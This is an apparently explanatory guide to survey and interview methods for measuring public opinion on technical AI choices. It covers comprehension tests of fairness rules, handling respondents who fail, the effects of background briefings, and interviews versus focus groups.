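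α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the questions/variance of the total score)

Here n is the number of questions. If the answers to different questions are unrelated, the two variances are equal and alpha is 0. If people who get one question right tend to get the others right, total scores vary more and alpha moves towards 1. Researchers often look for an alpha of at least 0.7, and the first study reached 0.71.

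People also explained the rule in their own words, which gave a separate test of whether they understood it. Those who explained it correctly averaged 7.7 out of 9, while those who explained it wrongly averaged 4.2, about what guessing would produce. People who said they had applied only the rule averaged 7.1, compared with 4.9 for those who had used their own ideas.

### Who understood less, and who liked the rule

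In early 2020, Saha and colleagues ran a second study with 349 people. It used only the hiring story, added illustrations to the explanations and randomly assigned each person one of four rules. Three of these rules depend on who turns out to be qualified, which makes them harder to picture. The table gives each rule's alpha for the original nine questions and its effect on the final score, after adjusting for education.

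| What must be equal for men and women | Alpha | Questions kept | Score compared with demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who get an offer (demographic parity) | 0.64 | 7 | – |
| Share of unqualified applicants who get an offer | 0.49 | 7 | 5 points lower |
| Share of qualified applicants who get no offer | 0.39 | 4 | 11 points lower |
| Both shares at once, among the qualified and the unqualified (equalised odds) | 0.62 | 8 | 8 points lower |

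For all 349 people, alpha was only 0.38. The researchers dropped questions that didn't fit with the others, separately for each rule, and turned the remaining scores into percentages. The average was 53%. Only the 11-point difference was statistically significant after they allowed for the number of models they tried. Even that difference calls for some caution, because people who saw different rules had scores based on different questions, and the four remaining questions may have been hard. But people's comments support the finding. Several didn't understand why a company would fail to hire qualified candidates, so the rule itself seemed strange to them.

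Education mattered more, with people who had at least a bachelor's degree scoring 14 points higher than those who hadn't finished high school when the rule was held constant. Adding age, gender or ethnicity didn't improve the statistical model. Confidence was a poor guide to the score, with a correlation of 0.39 in the first study and no relationship in the second. Half of the people in the second study said they relied at least partly on their own ideas of fairness, despite being told to use only the rule.

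People who understood a rule tended to like it less. In the first study, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 out of 9 on the test, and those who agreed averaged 5.5. In the second, the correlation between liking a rule and scoring well was very weak (−0.11). Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a fairness rule may also see what it sacrifices. Satisficing could produce the same pattern in the second study, where people responded to the statement "I like the hiring rule", because someone in a hurry might guess on the test and then tick "agree". It's a less convincing explanation for the first study, where people gave their opinions in their own words.

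Either way, a survey that reported only overall support for one of these rules could make it look more popular than it is among people who know what it does.

### Newer tests

Verheyden and colleagues made six of their nine test questions open-ended, because people can guess a multiple-choice answer or recognise a correct one they could not have produced themselves. Factual questions carried 16% of the marks, predictions about how the system would behave 36%, and explanations 48%. The median score was 40% before people used the dashboard for a set of tasks and 43% afterwards.

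The answers also showed why some people misjudged how well they understood the dashboard. When asked to explain their choices, some who felt they understood it gave answers like "because it is very clear". Others lost marks because they were too hesitant to commit to an answer, although what they wrote was good.

In one task, participants had to find the group, defined by a characteristic such as age or gender, that the system treated worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 named it correctly, 14 gave an unclear answer and 14 were wrong. The only significant predictor of success was time spent on the task, not how well people understood the measures. The dashboard made the worst scores easy to spot, so people could find the right group without knowing what the scores meant. A worked case therefore tests understanding only if people can't read the answer off the screen.

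Open questions take time to answer and to mark. Sessions averaged about 71 minutes. Two researchers independently marked a tenth of the open answers to check that they agreed, then one of them marked the rest. This is manageable for 70 people but would be expensive for 5,000. A large survey could give everyone two or three worked cases with fixed answers, and ask a random subsample to explain the option in their own words.

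McCall and colleagues used a simpler open question, inviting people to ask anything they still wanted to know about the technique. In their first survey, 252 of the 469 people sent in 310 questions. The text had already answered fewer than 5% of these, which suggests that most people had read it. Many people asked about hackers, or what would stop the researchers themselves from sharing the data. A few asked whether the technique was real, a doubt that a quiz would not have revealed. People who think an option is imaginary may not judge it carefully.

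Surveys on the design of AI systems don't always test understanding so directly. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, asked 109 people about system prompts, the instructions a company uses to shape how a chatbot behaves, which override what the user types. After explaining the idea with real examples from Anthropic and xAI, they found that 43% of respondents had known such instructions existed, 45% had suspected it and 12% had been unaware. On average, respondents rated their own knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100. Most wanted to see system prompts in some form (89%) and to have some influence over them (79%).

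Awareness and self-rated knowledge can't show whether people understood that system prompts take priority over user prompts. One participant saw no risk in system prompts because the AI "understands the prompts quite well", a remark that would make more sense about the prompts users type themselves. Neumann and colleagues explain the idea with a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content and a user who asks for a picture of Nintendo's Mario and Luigi. A survey could check for confusion by describing the same situation and asking whether the chatbot will draw the picture. Respondents who say it will haven't understood that the system prompt takes priority.

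### What to do with people who fail

Dropping everyone who fails the comprehension check changes who is in the sample, because people with less education fail more often. Suppose 1,000 people take a survey about an AI policy and half of them have degrees. Sixty percent of the graduates and 40% of the others support the policy, so overall support is 50%. If 80% of the graduates and 40% of the others pass the check, 400 graduates and 200 others remain, and the graduate share rises from half to two thirds. If people who pass have the same views as others with their level of education, 240 of the remaining graduates and 80 of the others support the policy. Support is then 320 out of 600, or 53.3%, even though nobody's views have changed.

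Real gaps can be larger. In Ma and colleagues' study, 32.1% of parents with a graduate degree passed on their first attempt, compared with 11.8% of those with a high school education. The study was too small to measure the difference precisely, but a researcher who kept only the parents who passed the first time would have excluded nearly nine in ten of the less educated group.

Reweighting can restore the balance between the groups. If each remaining graduate counts as 0.75 of a person and each remaining non-graduate as 1.5, the two groups are equal again and support returns to 50%. The result loses some precision, because 600 weighted answers give an estimate about as precise as 533 unweighted ones. The bigger problem is that reweighting works only if the people who passed have the same views as people with similar education who failed.

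Saha and colleagues' results suggest that they may not. Suppose that among the non-graduates, 25% of those who pass and 50% of those who fail support the policy. Support among all non-graduates is still 40%, but the reweighted estimate of national support is now 42.5% instead of 50%. Adding age, income or region to the weights would help only if those variables explained the difference between people who pass and people who fail. No weighting can show what the people who failed would have thought if they had understood the question.

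Re-teaching people who fail a comprehension quiz keeps more of them in the sample. In three of the six versions of Ma and colleagues' experiment, parents who fell short learned which questions they had got wrong, reviewed the material and retook the quiz. Of the 113 who did so, 66.4% improved, but only 29 (26%) reached the pass mark. Some of the improvement may have been luck, because people who score badly by chance tend to do better the next time, and no group retook the quiz without rereading the material. Many parents also changed right answers to wrong ones. In the version with the best retake results, they did this with about a fifth of the answers they had first got right.

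Re-teaching also takes time and patience. Of the parents who saw only the plain policy and took the quiz once, 17% found the process a burden, compared with 44% of those given the version that led to the most improvement. More explanation can also mislead people. Some of McCall and colleagues' respondents did worse on questions about the technique's limits when they had access to a page of frequently asked questions. Teaching respondents also means they no longer represent the wider public, who haven't had the lesson.

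Researchers can also keep all respondents and report the results by level of understanding. Ma and colleagues could do this in the three versions of their experiment that let parents agree to the policy whatever their score. Of the parents who reached the pass mark, 96.9% agreed, compared with 97.3% of those who didn't. Misunderstanding therefore can't explain why so many agreed, although only 32 parents in those versions had passed. If the figures had been 60% and 97%, a single average would have hidden the most important result. The method needs a sample large enough to divide, and researchers should choose the pass mark before seeing the answers.

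Verheyden and colleagues propose giving more weight to people who understand the options better when combining many people's preferences into one policy. That makes sense if the aim is a well-informed choice among fairness measures. For measuring public opinion, though, this weighting is a milder form of exclusion and has the same problem, because graduates would count for more.

Reporting one figure for all respondents, whether or not they understood the question, keeps the sample intact but mixes considered views with pseudo-opinions. This does little harm when nearly everyone understands the question. When half of the sample doesn't, the figure is weak evidence of what people want, even though it accurately records how they answered.

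Most surveys about technical options should probably publish the results for all respondents alongside separate results for those who passed and those who failed the comprehension test, with the education levels of each group. Excluding people is easier to defend when they fail an attention check, because answers to a question they haven't read don't show their opinions. People who have never heard of the subject need different treatment. Gallup's World Poll first asks whether a person is aware of AI and can skip the questions about attitudes if they aren't. The results still include those people as the share of the population that doesn't yet know what AI is.

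## How background information changes the answers

Researchers can explain a subject to people who have never heard of it and then ask what they think, instead of skipping them. Some people will judge an option they don't understand if the survey gives them no information. But if it gives them a lot, some will skim or quit, and whoever chose the information may have steered the others' answers.

Surveys about AI differ in how much they explain. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by researchers at two Swedish universities, opens by briefly defining AI as technology that lets machines do things that usually need human intelligence, such as guiding self-driving cars, analysing medical data and automating factories. The questionnaire has 48 questions, with sections on workplaces, policing and warfare. The introduction has no examples from the last two, so respondents have to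 think of their own. Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) briefed 3,610 registered American voters before asking them about regulation. The briefing first describes the new capacities AI has brought to many fields, then covers worries about accidental harm and misuse.

### The effort of reading and comparing

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands at one time. A long text raises it because readers have to remember the beginning when they reach the end. Adding options and attributes raises it faster, because their numbers multiply. Two options with four attributes each give a person eight facts to take in and four comparisons to make. Six options with nine attributes each give 54 facts and form 15 pairs, so comparing every pair on every attribute takes 135 comparisons. Hardly anyone will do that, and many people will take a shortcut (satisfice),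 such as looking only at the price.

For *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that uses AI to detect an irregular heartbeat. Eight pieces of information on the label came in two versions each, which makes 256 possible labels. To keep the task manageable, the researchers asked each person to choose between labels in 16 pairs and to rate only four labels in detail.

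People found the label easy to understand in 84% of the ratings, but in 27% they agreed that reading it was "too mentally demanding". Adding information did not significantly change that share. This is only mildly reassuring, because four of the eight pieces of information appeared on every label, so the longest label was not much longer than the shortest. More than three-quarters of the patients also had a bachelor's degree, and the analysis excluded anyone who gave up before completing 75% of the survey.

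The information affected some people more than others. People with good health literacy (the ability to read and use medical information) were 21 percentage points more likely to choose a device when its accuracy was high than when it was low. Among people with poor health literacy, the difference was 8 points. They may have cared less about accuracy, or they may have found the figures harder to understand.

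### The Information-and-Choice Questionnaire

In the early 1980s the Dutch researchers Willem Saris, Peter Neijens and Jan de Ridder designed a survey that both informs people and helps them use the information. They wanted to know how the Dutch public would prefer to generate electricity. Their method, the Information-and-Choice Questionnaire, has five steps:

1. The survey states a decision that the government really faces and explains why these options are on the list.
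2. It describes the consequences of each option. Experts with different views have agreed which consequences matter and checked the wording.
3. The respondent rates each consequence from −9 (a very big disadvantage) through 0 (irrelevant) to +9 (a very big advantage).
4. The survey adds up the ratings and shows the respondent the totals for each option.
5. The respondent chooses, and is free to go against the totals.

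The ratings reduce cognitive load because people consider one consequence at a time and don't have to keep the earlier ones in mind. According to the Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice Questionnaire*, an account from the group that developed the method, more than 70% of people choose in line with their own ratings, compared with 30% of those who receive the information without rating it. Some of that gap may arise because people who have just seen their totals feel they ought to follow them.

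Suppose a council has a backlog of housing benefit claims and can buy one of two AI systems. System A decides simple claims by itself. System B recommends a decision, and a clerk makes it. One respondent rates the consequences like this:

| Consequence | System A | Rating | System B | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Falls from 30 days to 3 | +7 | Falls from 30 days to 12 | +4 |
| Wrong decisions | 5 in 100 | −6 | 3 in 100 | −4 |
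| Cost | Saves £400,000 a year | +4 | Saves £100,000 a year | +1 |
| Clerks' jobs | Half the clerks move to other work | −3 | No change | 0 |
| Total | | 11 − 9 = +2 | | 5 − 4 = +1 |

System A scores one point higher than System B. The respondent can still choose B, perhaps because they don't think any saving makes up for wrongly refusing someone help with the rent. The researcher would then record that the respondent chose the option that scored lower on their own ratings.

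The total also depends on what the experts list. If they had added that claimants can talk to the person who decided their case, and the respondent had scored this +3 for B and 0 for A, B would have won 4 to 2. Splitting the saving into "lower council spending" and "more money for other services" could help A by counting the same benefit twice.

### Who makes use of the information

A later Dutch survey, reported in *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys* (van Knippenberg and Daamen, 1996), tested whether people with more education, or more interest in the issue, made better use of the information. Interviewers visited 991 adults at home in the winter of 1993–94. Respondents practised on a made-up decision and then chose two of six ways to supply the country's electricity: coal, coal with most of the carbon dioxide removed, natural gas, nuclear power, energy saving and very strict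 energy saving. The researchers ranked the ten permitted pairs by each respondent's own ratings and noted the rank of the chosen pair.

A rank of 1 means that a respondent chose the best-matching pair, and random choices would average 5.5. The average was 2.16 among the most educated respondents and 3.02 among the least educated. People who were more involved in the energy issue also did better, averaging 2.32 compared with 2.79 for those less involved. The gap between education groups was not enormous. Among the most educated, 55% chose the top-ranked pair, compared with 46% of the least educated and the 10% expected from random choice.

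The difference in stability was larger. Two months later, 202 respondents made the same decision again without the information. On a scale from 0 (the same two options) to 2 (two different ones), the average change was 0.51 for the most educated and 1.13 for the least educated. Picking at random from the ten pairs both times would have given an average of about 1.24. So the least educated respondents, as a group, were not much more consistent than chance, even though their first choices had matched their ratings fairly well. They may have followed the information while it was in front of them and forgotten it afterwards.

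The survey cannot show how much the questionnaire contributed to the stability of the other respondents' preferences, because it had no uninformed group for comparison. Van Knippenberg and Daamen point out that educated people may have steadier preferences with or without a briefing. They also asked people how far the questionnaire had changed their opinions. The least educated reported the largest effect, but the effect people reported had almost no relationship to how well their choice matched their ratings (a correlation of −0.03). Asking respondents whether the information helped is therefore a poor way to find out whether it did.

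In a more direct test, Corinne van der Salm, van Knippenberg and Daamen gave different respondents different information and found that their choices differed significantly. Earlier studies had left open the possibility that the rating exercise alone changed people's choices, but this experiment showed that people were responding to the content of the information. A different committee of experts could therefore have produced a different public preference.

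### Carbon capture with and without a briefing

In late 2004, researchers in the Netherlands used an ordinary survey and an Information-and-Choice Questionnaire to ask about the same six technologies, which all involved capturing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and storing it underground. Most people had never heard of these options, as is the case with many technical choices about AI.

*Pseudo-opinions on CCS technologies* (Daamen, de Best-Waldhober and colleagues, 2009) describes an ordinary survey of 327 people about six carbon capture and storage (CCS) technologies. Of these people, 38% did not know what carbon dioxide was. Depending on the technology, 40% to 56% graded it out of ten just after saying they had never heard of it. Respondents graded all six technologies again about twelve minutes later. The correlation between the two grades was around 0.35, so the first grade explained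 only about 12% of the variation in the second. In a follow-up with 300 people, a slightly annoying task between the two rounds lowered the average grades for four of the technologies.

The informed survey took far more preparation. *Informed Public Opinions on CO2-Capture and Storage Technologies* (de Best-Waldhober, Daamen and Faaij, 2009) reports that the team interviewed 14 experts, had seven check the material, and asked another group to agree on which less important consequences to cut. They tested the survey on 23 teenagers with little education and then on 100 average citizens. The final version went to a representative sample of 995 people, who filled it in on a computer at home. For one option, a network of fuel cells running on natural gas, they rated nine consequences, from roadworks to a rise of about a fifth in household energy bills.

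The information barely changed the average grades. The six technologies averaged between 5.61 and 6.23 when uninformed people first graded them, and between 5.94 and 6.51 in the informed survey. The largest difference for any one technology was about half a point.

A much shorter text had a bigger effect on opinion of one of these technologies, extracting methane from coal beds. Between the two rounds of the ordinary survey, respondents read a little about global warming and how storing carbon dioxide would help, and the technology's average grade rose from 5.61 to 6.45. In the informed survey, where people also read about its drawbacks, it scored 5.94. The samples were different, but the comparison suggests that a few favourable sentences can move opinion further than a full account of the pros and cons. A researcher who adds a short explanation to a survey about AI, meaning only to clarify,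 could easily have the same effect.

### Experiments on information about AI

The most careful test of information about AI disguised the briefing as paid work. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tracked more than 1,500 American workers. Each worker read eight expert comments and judged how positive they were. Some read about AI and others, for comparison, about fashion. In the AI groups, seven of the eight comments leaned the same way. Four to seven days later, the workers answered questions about using algorithms in government, in what looked like an unrelated survey from a different employer.

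Workers who had read mostly favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who had read mostly unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Favourable comments also persuaded people who had started out sceptical. But the average effect across all the uses of AI was small, and opinions on using AI in parole decisions hardly changed. The experiment also tested having an algorithm as a boss, which made no difference to people's views on policy.

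Much of the information that changed people's minds consisted of experts' predictions, although King's College London describes it as factual. Nearly all of what any one person read about AI pointed in one direction, so the experiment measured the effect of a one-sided briefing. The experiment took place in early 2023, when only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT. People who now use AI every week have more experience of their own to draw on, so the same eight comments might well sway them less.

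Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts, of seven to eight pages. One was a packet of articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After reading it, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether developers or users are responsible for harm did not change, and their views on whether AI will replace human workers did not change overall. The evidence is strongest for the change in views of AI's effect on society, because people answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about safety testing were different before and after, which could explain some of that change.

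The other packets explained language models or recommendation systems in neutral terms. Half of the readers got a version with human-like language, such as saying that models "think", and half got a version without it. The human-like language made little or no difference to their opinions. At least in a single sitting, the facts people read seem to affect their opinions more than whether the wording is human-like.

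Background information sometimes changes few answers. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, participants rated contributions to a political debate and answered questions about AI. They then learned which contributions a language model had written and answered the questions again. More than 90% gave the same answers. The information may have had little bearing on the questions, or participants may not have wanted to contradict their answers from a few minutes earlier. Researchers can avoid the second problem by giving the information to a random half of the sample and asking everyone only once.

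The closest evidence on how "don't know" answers change concerns experience of using AI. *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) followed 5,899 people from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, to 2024. Among those who had been unsure about AI in healthcare, people who went on to use ChatGPT had about three times the odds of coming to see AI in healthcare as beneficial. However, participants chose for themselves whether to use ChatGPT, and people who were warming to AI may have been more likely to try it.

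An experiment could compare the share of "don't know" answers with and without a briefing. A lower share with the briefing would be hard to interpret, though, because some people would have learned enough to form a view and others only enough to guess.

### Length, video and dropout

Hou and colleagues paid people $16.50 for a task that involved reading a long text and took 38 minutes on average. They excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right, which removed 16% of those who read about language models but only 5% of those who read about recommendation systems. Either the text about language models or its questions were harder. People who take a ten-minute survey for a dollar or two would probably read less carefully.

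The Information-and-Choice Questionnaire is long, but Van Knippenberg and Daamen cite research by Neijens which found that about as many people failed to respond as in an ordinary survey, and that they were the same sort of people. In Van Knippenberg and Daamen's own survey, however, an interviewer was in the respondent's home, and sending an interviewer away is harder than quitting an online survey.

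Video doesn't seem to have a clear advantage over long text as a way to give people background information. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared four ways of presenting a foreign policy subject: an AI-generated video, a long text, a long text with pictures and a short text. The video moved opinions about as much as the plain long text and slightly less than the one with pictures. The video and both long texts had more effect than the short text on every measure except attentiveness. A bigger shift in opinion isn't necessarily a success for a researcher who wants to inform people without persuading them. A better test would be whether people understood more from the video than from the text.

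Most of this evidence is missing for AI itself. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered for June 2026, assigns people to one of three video conditions and measures their expectations about jobs and views on regulation. This design can show whether a video's content matters, but not whether video works better than text. None of the AI experiments above randomly varied the length of a briefing and counted how many people rushed or quit.

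There is just as little evidence on layered explanations, which give a short summary and let people open more detail if they want it. They could suit a mixed audience because nobody has to read more than they can manage, but people who already know or care about AI may open more layers, which would widen the gap between them and everyone else. McCall and colleagues' page of frequently asked questions backfired for some respondents, which is another reason for caution.

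### Existing opinion and informed opinion

An informed opinion is the view a person reports after receiving relevant information, while an existing opinion is the view they held beforehand. Researchers disagree about which is worth measuring.

The argument for measuring existing opinion is that the public actually holds it. People vote, complain and decide whether to use a product based on what they know now. A politician who wants to know how voters would react next week to a new AI law has little use for the views of 1,000 people who have just studied it.

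Supporters of informed opinion reply that people may have no existing opinion to measure on unfamiliar subjects. CATO2's *Informed public opinions on CO2 mitigation options in the Netherlands*, a report from a later stage of the carbon capture research, argues that uninformed opinions change too easily to predict what people will think in future. The grades that shifted within twelve minutes support that. Van Knippenberg and Daamen add that governments often introduce new policies with large information campaigns, so an informed survey may show how opinion will change.

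That prediction depends on the public receiving balanced information like the survey's, which rarely happens. People hear about a new technology from companies, campaigners, newspapers and friends. In the informed survey on carbon capture, at most 6.4% of people found any one technology so unacceptable that they would consider taking action against it. Yet in 2010 the Dutch government dropped a plan to store carbon dioxide under the town of Barendrecht after strong local opposition. The comparison is imperfect, because the survey asked a national sample about a general option and the town was judging a project beneath its own houses. Still, the government would have been unwise to treat the survey as a forecast. De Best-Waldhober and colleagues describe their result only as potential support.

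People's existing opinions are a better guide to how they will react now, while the opinions they form after receiving background information better indicate what they might accept if they understood the choice. For a technical decision about AI that few people have considered, informed opinions are usually more useful if the information is fair.

Briefings are hard to make fair because they all leave things out. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, adding a statement that a regulator had approved the device made people 13 percentage points more likely to choose it. The statement would be relevant to any patient, but whoever decides whether to include it affects the result. The list of options matters too. The carbon capture survey did not offer renewable or nuclear energy, and de Best-Waldhober and colleagues warn that people might have judged the six technologies differently if those options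 had been included.

Having an AI system write the background information would not remove the problem. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on four disputed issues. Those who saw an AI-generated summary shifted their attitudes and policy support towards whichever side the summary favoured.

Van Knippenberg and Daamen told respondents when experts disagreed. Their survey reported that most experts thought nuclear power would not help to spread nuclear weapons, but that some thought it would. This works when the disputes are few. Experts disagree about the size of AI's risks, its likely effects on jobs and how well safety tests work, and a survey that reported every dispute would soon become too long to read.

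Researchers can measure how much a briefing changes the answers. They can question a random half of the sample without giving any background, offering a "don't know" option, and brief the other half before questioning them. The first half's answers give an estimate of existing opinion, the second half's give an estimate of informed opinion, and the difference between them is the effect of the briefing. With 500 people in each half, a difference of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance. A larger survey could add a third group and give it a briefing written by experts whose views differ from those of the experts who wrote the first. If the two briefings led to similar answers, it would be much harder to dismiss the result as a product of who wrote the briefing.

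## Understanding and discussion in interviews and focus groups

Whoever writes the briefing for a survey has to guess what people will misunderstand, whereas an interviewer can find out during the conversation. Suppose a woman prefers an AI system that decides housing benefit claims by itself, because she assumes that a clerk will check its decisions. An interviewer who asks for her reason will hear the mistake, and can explain that nobody checks the decisions and ask her again. Both answers are worth keeping, because the first shows what a survey would have recorded.

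### What an interviewer can do, and what it costs

In an overview of focus groups, Krueger describes how some social scientists in the late 1930s came to distrust interviews with fixed questionnaires. Respondents could choose only from the answers offered, so a researcher could unintentionally influence the findings by leaving something out.

When interviewers explain a system in conversation, no two interviewees get quite the same briefing. One might ask whether claimants can appeal and learn that they can, while another doesn't think to ask and judges the system without knowing. Interviewers also get better at explaining, so the tenth person may hear a clearer account than the first. If later interviewees like the system more, researchers can't tell whether those people would have liked it more anyway or just heard a better explanation. In the Dutch research on carbon capture, a few favourable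 sentences seemed to raise one technology's grade, and an interviewer can easily say that much in passing.

Interviewers can also lead people without explaining anything. If an interviewer says "good" after one answer and nothing after another, the person may work out which answer the interviewer wanted.

When several interviewers share the work, their habits make the answers less independent. If each of them does m interviews, a total of n interviews is worth only about

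n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ measures how alike the answers collected by the same interviewer are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). If three interviewers do 20 interviews each and ρ is 0.05, their 60 interviews are worth about 31. Using a single interviewer doesn't solve the problem, because that person's habits then affect every answer and there is nobody to compare them with.

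Researchers can limit these effects by agreeing on standard explanations beforehand and transcribing the interviewer's words as well as the respondent's. They can also ask for people's own ideas before suggesting any. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025) describes 18 interviews at a German IT consulting company about what employees wanted explained in their personnel management software. Nine people used a ready-made list of categories from the start, while the other nine spoke freely before using it. The second format took 16 minutes on average instead of 12, but it let the researchers see what people raised by themselves and what they added once they had the list.

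### What changes in a group

*Focus Groups*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, treats focus groups as a different method from interviews, one in which the researcher studies the group and its interactions rather than each member.

Group discussion can help people understand a subject like AI because members can fill gaps in each other's knowledge and in the moderator's. One may have worked in a benefits office, another may be good with percentages, and a third may once have lost an appeal. Members can also challenge a weak argument that a polite interviewer would let pass.

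Each person gets less time to talk in a focus group than in an interview. Robinson's *Individual versus group interviews* compared ten groups of eight people with 40 individual interviews about fast food and the environment. People interviewed alone had at least 20 minutes to talk, while those in groups had an average of 7.5 minutes. Both settings produced the same number of common views, which Robinson defined as those raised in at least 15% of the individual interviews. In the groups, people raised common views earlier and discussed them for longer, while rarer views came up late and got little attention. The individual interviews had no such pattern.

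Robinson counts this as an advantage of groups, because an observer can quickly hear which opinions are widespread. It is also a risk. If a computer has wrongly refused one participant's claim, the group may barely discuss that experience, even though it may be the most useful thing anyone could contribute.

Some people will keep quiet in focus groups, especially if they have something to lose. For *Bullying Experiences of South Korean Nursing Students During Clinical Practice*, researchers held three groups of seven students and chose moderators from outside the students' own institutions to make the students less likely to censor themselves. Employees discussing the AI system that ranks their performance might need the same protection, though an outside moderator can't do much if they are afraid to speak in front of colleagues.

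### An employment algorithm explained to people alone and in groups

*Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) studied how people without technical knowledge come to understand an AI system alone and in groups. The researchers held 12 individual interviews and eight focus groups with 31 people in total, all in person. The system was an algorithm that a private company developed for Austria's public employment agency. It never went live, and the project stopped in 2021 because of privacy objections.

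The algorithm estimated a person's chance of finding a job from characteristics including age, education, nationality and work history. It used logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability. According to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), the agency would give less support to job-seekers with high chances because it expected them to find work quickly, give regular support to those with medium chances, and refer those with low chances to another facility. A counsellor could overrule the algorithm but had to give a reason.

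The study had five steps:

1. Participants read a mock newspaper article with arguments for and against the system. They rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and voted on whether the agency should use it.
2. They received sheets of paper that each answered one question, such as "Who operates the system?" There were 36 sheets, which covered the data, the workings of the system, its use and its political context at three levels of detail. Participants started with the basic sheets and could ask for the others.
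3. They answered four multiple-choice questions about Harald, a fictional job-seeker: whether he could change the data about him, whether his chances were high, medium or low, what support he would get, and whether he could appeal.
4. Each group, but not the people interviewed alone, spent ten minutes reaching a joint decision on whether the agency should use the system.
5. Everyone rated their understanding and voted again. In the groups, people did this on slips of paper that the others could not see.

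The table shows averages and vote counts worked out from the individual results in the preprint.

| Participants | Number | Correct answers out of 4 | Self-rated understanding at the end | Private votes in favour, before and after | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: retired volunteers | 4 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1, then 4 | Yes |
| B: charity staff and volunteers | 4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3, then 0 | No |
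| C: job counsellors and a trainer | 3 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0, then 1 | No |
| D: former job-seekers | 3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0, then 1 | No |
| E: job-seekers | 3 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 0, then 1 | No |
| F: job-seekers | 5 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4, then 3 | No |
| G: managers and training staff | 4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2, then 1 | No |
| H: job trainers and colleagues | 5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0, then 0 | No |
| Interviewed alone | 12 | 3.2 | 3.9 | Mostly against | None |

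People interviewed alone averaged 3.2 correct answers out of four, compared with 2.2 for people in groups. Interviewees often calculated Harald's exact chance of finding a job, but no group did. The basic sheet showed the weights only roughly, as pluses and minuses, and a more detailed sheet gave the exact numbers. Group G estimated Harald's chances by comparing him with another fictional job-seeker. One member kept asking how to calculate the figure and why the rough and exact weights differed, but the group didn't settle either question. Layered explanations can cause this kind of trouble because people may not realise that the fact they need is in a more detailed layer.

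Schmude and colleagues suggest that people could concentrate better on their own than in groups. Individuals often read all the sheets on a subject in one go, which people in groups hardly ever did. Individuals also tended to ask for at least as many sheets as groups did, even though a group could divide up the reading.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor indicator of whether they had answered correctly. After reading the sheets, 12 of the 43 participants rated their understanding higher than before, 11 rated it lower and 20 gave the same rating. The correlation between the final rating and the number of correct answers was 0.34, and only 0.19 without Group H, whose members had both high ratings and high scores. Among those interviewed alone, one participant who chose the top rating got two questions right, while another who chose 2 out of 5 got three right.

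Yet people said they had learned something. One participant still called their understanding "good" but added that it was now much better informed. Schmude and colleagues think people rate their understanding against how much they now know there is to understand, so learning more can leave the rating unchanged or lower it. They recommend also asking people how much information they feel they have.

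People interviewed alone often missed having others to talk to. A rehabilitation counsellor said that you can think very intensely on your own, but people with other professional backgrounds might have completely different thoughts.

### How much the scores prove

People interviewed alone scored higher on understanding AI than people in groups, but Schmude and colleagues did not assign participants to the two settings at random. Eleven of the 12 people interviewed alone had been to university, compared with 15 of the 31 in groups. When only university graduates are compared, the averages are 3.2 alone and 2.9 in groups, and the gap shrinks by about two-thirds. With so few people, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

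People interviewed alone also had 20 minutes to read and 20 for the questions, while groups had 15 for each. The researchers did this to give everyone 40 minutes with the sheets, since the groups spent another ten on their joint decision. But the groups made that decision after the questions, so the extra ten minutes couldn't help them answer.

The 31 scores from the groups are also far from independent. About three-quarters of the variation is between groups rather than within them, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.7. By the formula used for interviewers, the 31 people then provide only as much information as ten or eleven independent ones. A single group can therefore change the result. Without Group H, the average for graduates in groups falls from 2.9 to 2.5, and the gap widens again.

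All five members of Group H answered every question correctly, but that doesn't prove that all five understood the system. They found the information together, so one person's correct answer could become everyone's. They also estimated Harald's chances, while people on their own calculated them exactly. This shows that people on their own worked more carefully, but an estimate was enough to put Harald in the right category.

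The study is therefore good evidence that people read and calculate more when they are alone, but weak evidence that they understand more as a result. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in the abstract of the journal version, where they credit single interviews with "focused understanding" and no longer mention better performance on the tasks. To test the effect properly, researchers would have to assign people at random, give them equal time, and question each person alone afterwards about a new job-seeker.

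### How the groups decided

Eleven of the 31 people in groups changed their private vote. Six moved towards the system and five against it, so the total in favour rose only from ten to eleven, and an average would have hidden almost all of this movement.

In Group B, all three people who had supported the system turned against it. One of them had read the sheet with the weights and was shocked that the algorithm favoured men over women, and that caring duties counted only against women. Another had wanted to relieve the agency's staff, but called these "strong arguments". Supporters of focus groups hope for discussions like this, in which one member finds a relevant fact and the others change their minds after hearing it. Schmude and colleagues wonder what would have happened if the same persuasive person had argued in favour.

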